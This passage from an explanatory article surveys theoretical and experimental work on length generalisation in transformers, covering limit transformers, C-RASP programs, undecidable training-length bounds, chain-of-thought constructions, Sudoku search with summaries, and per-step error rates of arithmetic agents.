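Gradient descent is hard to analyse, so theorists have studied an idealised form of training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a learner that chooses, for every $n$, a transformer with a context of $n$ tokens that gives the right output on all inputs of up to $n/2$ tokens. Among the transformers that do this, it chooses one that is about as simple as possible, meaning that it has few layers and heads, low precision, small weights and little attention between distant positions.

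Huang and colleagues prove that the learner's choices stay simple and are eventually right on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens exactly when one fixed procedure, which they call a limit transformer, computes the target at every length. A limit transformer has constant depth, width and precision, and it can use position only through an encoding that repeats after a fixed number of tokens and through attention to tokens at fixed distances. The guarantee holds because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many possible procedures. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so sufficiently long training inputs rule them all out.

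To decide whether a task qualifies, researchers use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier positions with some property and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check that brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep. The number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones must stay between 0 and 4 at every position and equal 0 at the end. Every C-RASP program corresponds to a limit transformer, so idealised training succeeds on any task that such a program solves.

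No C-RASP program can check for an even number of 1s, which fits the transformer's score of 52% in the DeepMind study and a similar score in the tests by Li and Cotterell described earlier. But the theory also predicts that transformers can learn $a^nb^n$, which takes only a comparison of two counts and a check that no b comes before an a. Li and Cotterell's best transformer got only 83.3% on longer strings. This doesn't refute the theorem, which guarantees success only when the training strings are long enough, without specifying that length. Training strings of up to 40 symbols may have been too short, or gradient descent may have found a procedure that the idealised learner would have rejected.

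### How long the training examples have to be

The training strings needed to learn a small program can be fairly short. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a formula for the length needed for one-layer programs and a restricted class of two-layer programs. To learn whether a string has more a's than b's with one-layer programs, it is enough to train on strings up to a length proportional to the square of the largest constant in the program.

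In general, no such formula can exist. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two layers. Their proof shows how strings can represent multiplication. The string for $2 \times 3 = 6$ is

$$xx\;\,zzyZZY\;\,zzyZZY\;\,zzyZZY$$

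The string contains two x's, three y's and six z's. A C-RASP program can check the pattern by counting. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. Such checks can be combined into a program that accepts at least one string exactly when a given equation has a solution in whole numbers.

No algorithm can compute a length by which any two different programs of a given size must disagree on some string. If one could, we could test the equation's program on all strings up to that length. If the program rejected them all, it would be equivalent to a program that rejects everything, and the equation would have no solution. But no algorithm can decide which of these equations have solutions (Hilbert's tenth problem).

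Fixed precision makes the necessary example length computable, but for these transformers it can still grow exponentially with the size of the program. For example, a program that accepts strings with at least $2^{20}$ a's has a constant that takes only about 20 bits to write down. On strings of fewer than 1,048,576 symbols, it behaves just like a program that rejects everything, so no set of examples shorter than that can distinguish the two programs.

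These are worst cases, and most tasks people care about don't involve a threshold at a million. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) points out that transformers generalise well in practice on the languages that fixed-precision transformers can express. Still, the theorems imply that no training length set in advance is safe for every task. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to add 15-digit numbers couldn't add 20-digit ones, although training on 30 digits was enough for 60. Increasing the model size from 50 million to 3 billion parameters didn't help.

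### Chains of thought that carry over

Intermediate steps should make long computations easier to learn because each step is simple, but the network also has to find the right information for each step. The usual way of writing the steps can make this hard. Suppose a transformer reads $n$ symbols and then checks whether the number of 1s is even by writing "even" or "odd" for each symbol in turn. To write the fourth step, it has to read the fourth symbol, which is about $n$ places back. That distance changes with the length of the input, and a limit transformer can attend only to fixed distances.

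Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, describe a chain that needs no such lookup. The network alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. On 1101, which has three 1s, it writes four words and correctly ends on "odd". At each step, it only compares these two counts.

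For harder problems, there may be no chain of thought that a transformer can learn from short examples and extend to longer inputs. Kraus and colleagues prove that with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, idealised training is guaranteed to carry over to longer inputs only for problems in TC0. If a problem is outside TC0, the idealised learner keeps failing on sufficiently long inputs, however long its training examples become. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that chains of thought let a transformer go beyond TC0 in principle, but by Kraus and colleagues' theorem, it is not guaranteed to learn to do so from short examples.

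The theorem's TC0 must include circuit families that no algorithm can generate, because the theorem would otherwise contradict the proof by Jiang and colleagues that learnable chains can recognise every language over a single letter that a Turing machine can recognise. With these families included, TC0 contains every single-letter language.

The difficulty in simulating a Turing machine with a transformer comes from two operations, finding a particular tape cell and finding the last symbol written there. Kraus and colleagues give each cell a unique "signpost" token and have the network record changes of symbol instead of the symbols themselves. If a cell starts blank and the text records the changes blank to 1, 1 to 0 and 0 to 1, there are two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the cell now contains a 1. The network can therefore find the current symbol by counting changes, without determining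 which came last.

With signposts in its chain of thought, a transformer can learn under idealised training to simulate any Turing machine, using a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's running time. But Turing-completeness requires one fixed network for all inputs, and here the vocabulary has to grow with the tape. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch to write chains of thought did not generalise to longer inputs for parity, Boolean formulas or sequences of rearrangements. Adding signposts and recorded changes improved this, and including them in prompts also helped existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

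Jiang and colleagues tested their constructions on five number problems, including whether a number is prime and whether one number is the product of two others. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 100 symbols. The table gives the range of accuracy across the five problems.

| How the input writes numbers | Positional encoding | 1–100 symbols | 101–200 | 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As strings of one letter, so that 5 is aaaaa | none | 99.90–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.70–100% |
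| In binary | their relative encoding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| In binary | none | 64.4–95.0% | 0.02–0.40% | 0% |

Their theory predicts this pattern, since counts are enough for numbers written with one letter but lose the order of binary digits. Still, the test on primes is small, because there are only 200 one-letter strings with lengths from 101 to 300. The binary networks also can't have learned the construction in the proof, which would write more than $10^{30}$ tokens for an input of 100 symbols. A score near zero is far worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so the researchers presumably counted an answer as correct only if the steps were correct too.

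### Learning to search for Sudoku solutions

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* tests a much longer computation. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard Sudoku program. The program picks the empty cell with the fewest possible digits, tries those digits in order, and goes back to its last guess when some cell has no digit left. The training text lists each cell the program visits and the digits still possible in that cell.

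Some of the networks wrote the whole search as one continuous text. The others stopped after about 512 tokens, summarized the given digits and current guesses, and continued from the summary alone. With vectors of 512 numbers, six layers were about enough for the networks that wrote summaries, and adding more layers improved them little.

The networks without summaries failed on searches much longer than those they had trained on. This was to be expected, but the six-layer network that had trained on searches of up to 16,384 tokens also did badly at lengths well inside its training range. The researchers tried three remedies:

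| Change to the six-layer network | Result on searches of up to 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|
| 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | practically no change |
| 50 billion training tokens instead of 20 billion | much better on short searches, still a sharp drop on long ones |
| eight layers instead of six | near-perfect accuracy |

This result fits their theorem, in which the network's size grows with the length of the text but its precision barely grows. The older constructions would have suggested using more bits. The experiment doesn't prove that six layers are too few, and Brösamle and Eckstein say they would need longer runs with other training settings to show this. The experiment also shows that these networks don't store positions as Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does, because that construction already fails at the seventh tape cell in bfloat16, the 16-bit format used here.

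A larger network with summaries, which had twelve layers and 85 million parameters, solved puzzles that required far longer searches than any in its training data. The program needs between 1.1 and 9.5 million tokens for each of the hundred hardest puzzles in the test set.

| Longest search in training | Solved, of 10,000 random puzzles | Solved, of the 100 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 99.34% | 69 |
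| 4,096 | 99.96% | 92 |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | 91 |
| 16,384 | 99.95% | 94 |

The network trained on searches of up to 4,096 tokens solved most puzzles that needed searches at least 265 times as long. Summaries make this possible because every Sudoku has 81 cells, so the current state of the search always fits into a short text. A finite automaton could in principle carry out the same search. The experiment therefore shows that a small transformer can learn a procedure and repeat it reliably for millions of steps, but it does not show that the transformer can manage a growing memory.

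### Errors per step

If a network makes a fatal error with probability $p$ at each step, it completes $T$ steps with probability $(1-p)^T$, and half of all runs fail within about $0.69/p$ steps. By this formula, the Sudoku network that solved 92 of the hardest puzzles makes at most about one fatal error per 13 million tokens of search. At that rate, half of all runs would still be correct after nine million tokens.

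General-purpose language models made far more errors in the arithmetic tests from *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. As described earlier, GLM4.5-air got 72.9% of the expressions right alone and 83.4% as an agent, which corresponds to 352 and 216 failures. The benchmark had 100 expressions for each of thirteen lengths, so these failures imply the following rates if each operator is equally likely to ruin the answer:

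| GLM4.5-air | Error rate per operator | Half of all answers wrong at |
|---|---|---|
| alone | about 3.2% | 21 operators |
| as an agent | about 1.8% | 39 operators |

The rates can't be quite constant, because at 30 operators they would give the agent a lead of about 21 percentage points, and the actual lead was 35. This is probably because the model working alone makes more errors per operator on longer expressions, where it has to keep track of more intermediate results.

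The agent was also allowed to write more. It made two calls per operator with up to 512 tokens each, or up to 30,720 tokens for 30 operators, while a single answer could have at most 1,024. Writing out the whole remaining expression after each of 30 operations takes at least 930 tokens, even if every number is a single token, so a model that did this in a single answer would have come close to the limit. But only 11 answers were cut off or badly formatted, so few hit the limit.

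A loop with outside memory doesn't prevent mistakes within a round. Of the agent's mathematical errors, 60 came from choosing the wrong operator and 66 from miscalculating. When Qiao and colleagues gave GLM4.5-air and Qwen3-8B eight attempts at each problem, accuracy still fell as the expressions got longer, and without the loop it fell almost to zero on the longest ones.

These models are small or mid-sized, and the strongest current models probably make fewer errors. The Sudoku network's error rate is about 200,000 times lower than the agent's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Sudoku network trained on 20 billion tokens of a single procedure and one arithmetic operation takes many tokens.

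### Which limit comes first

The arithmetic agents make errors long before they reach the limits of context length or numerical precision. An expression with 39 operators takes only about 80 tokens of a million-token window. With six decimal places, the proof by Qiao and colleagues that fixed precision causes mistakes applies only at about $6 \times 10^{18}$ repeated symbols per layer.

Training length was the first limit reached by the Sudoku networks without summaries, except for the six-layer network, which was limited even earlier by its size. Precision made no difference at 16,384 tokens. With summaries, the error rate was low enough that a run could last longer than a context window of a million tokens. The window would then become the limit only if the state of the search no longer fitted into a summary, as might happen on a much larger board.

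Precision can be the first limit a model reaches in tasks that depend on exact counts. Park and colleagues proved that transformers without positional encodings, running in bfloat16, can't represent every function of the token counts on inputs of 1,152 tokens or more. A model with a very low error rate could still fail at such a task within an ordinary context window.

Repeating each step can reduce a model's errors. If the arithmetic agent's errors were independent, running every round three times and keeping the result that came up at least twice would cut its error rate from 1.8% to about 0.09% per operator. It would then get half of its answers right on problems with about 750 operators. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Repetition would not help a model whose window is too small to hold what the task requires it to remember.
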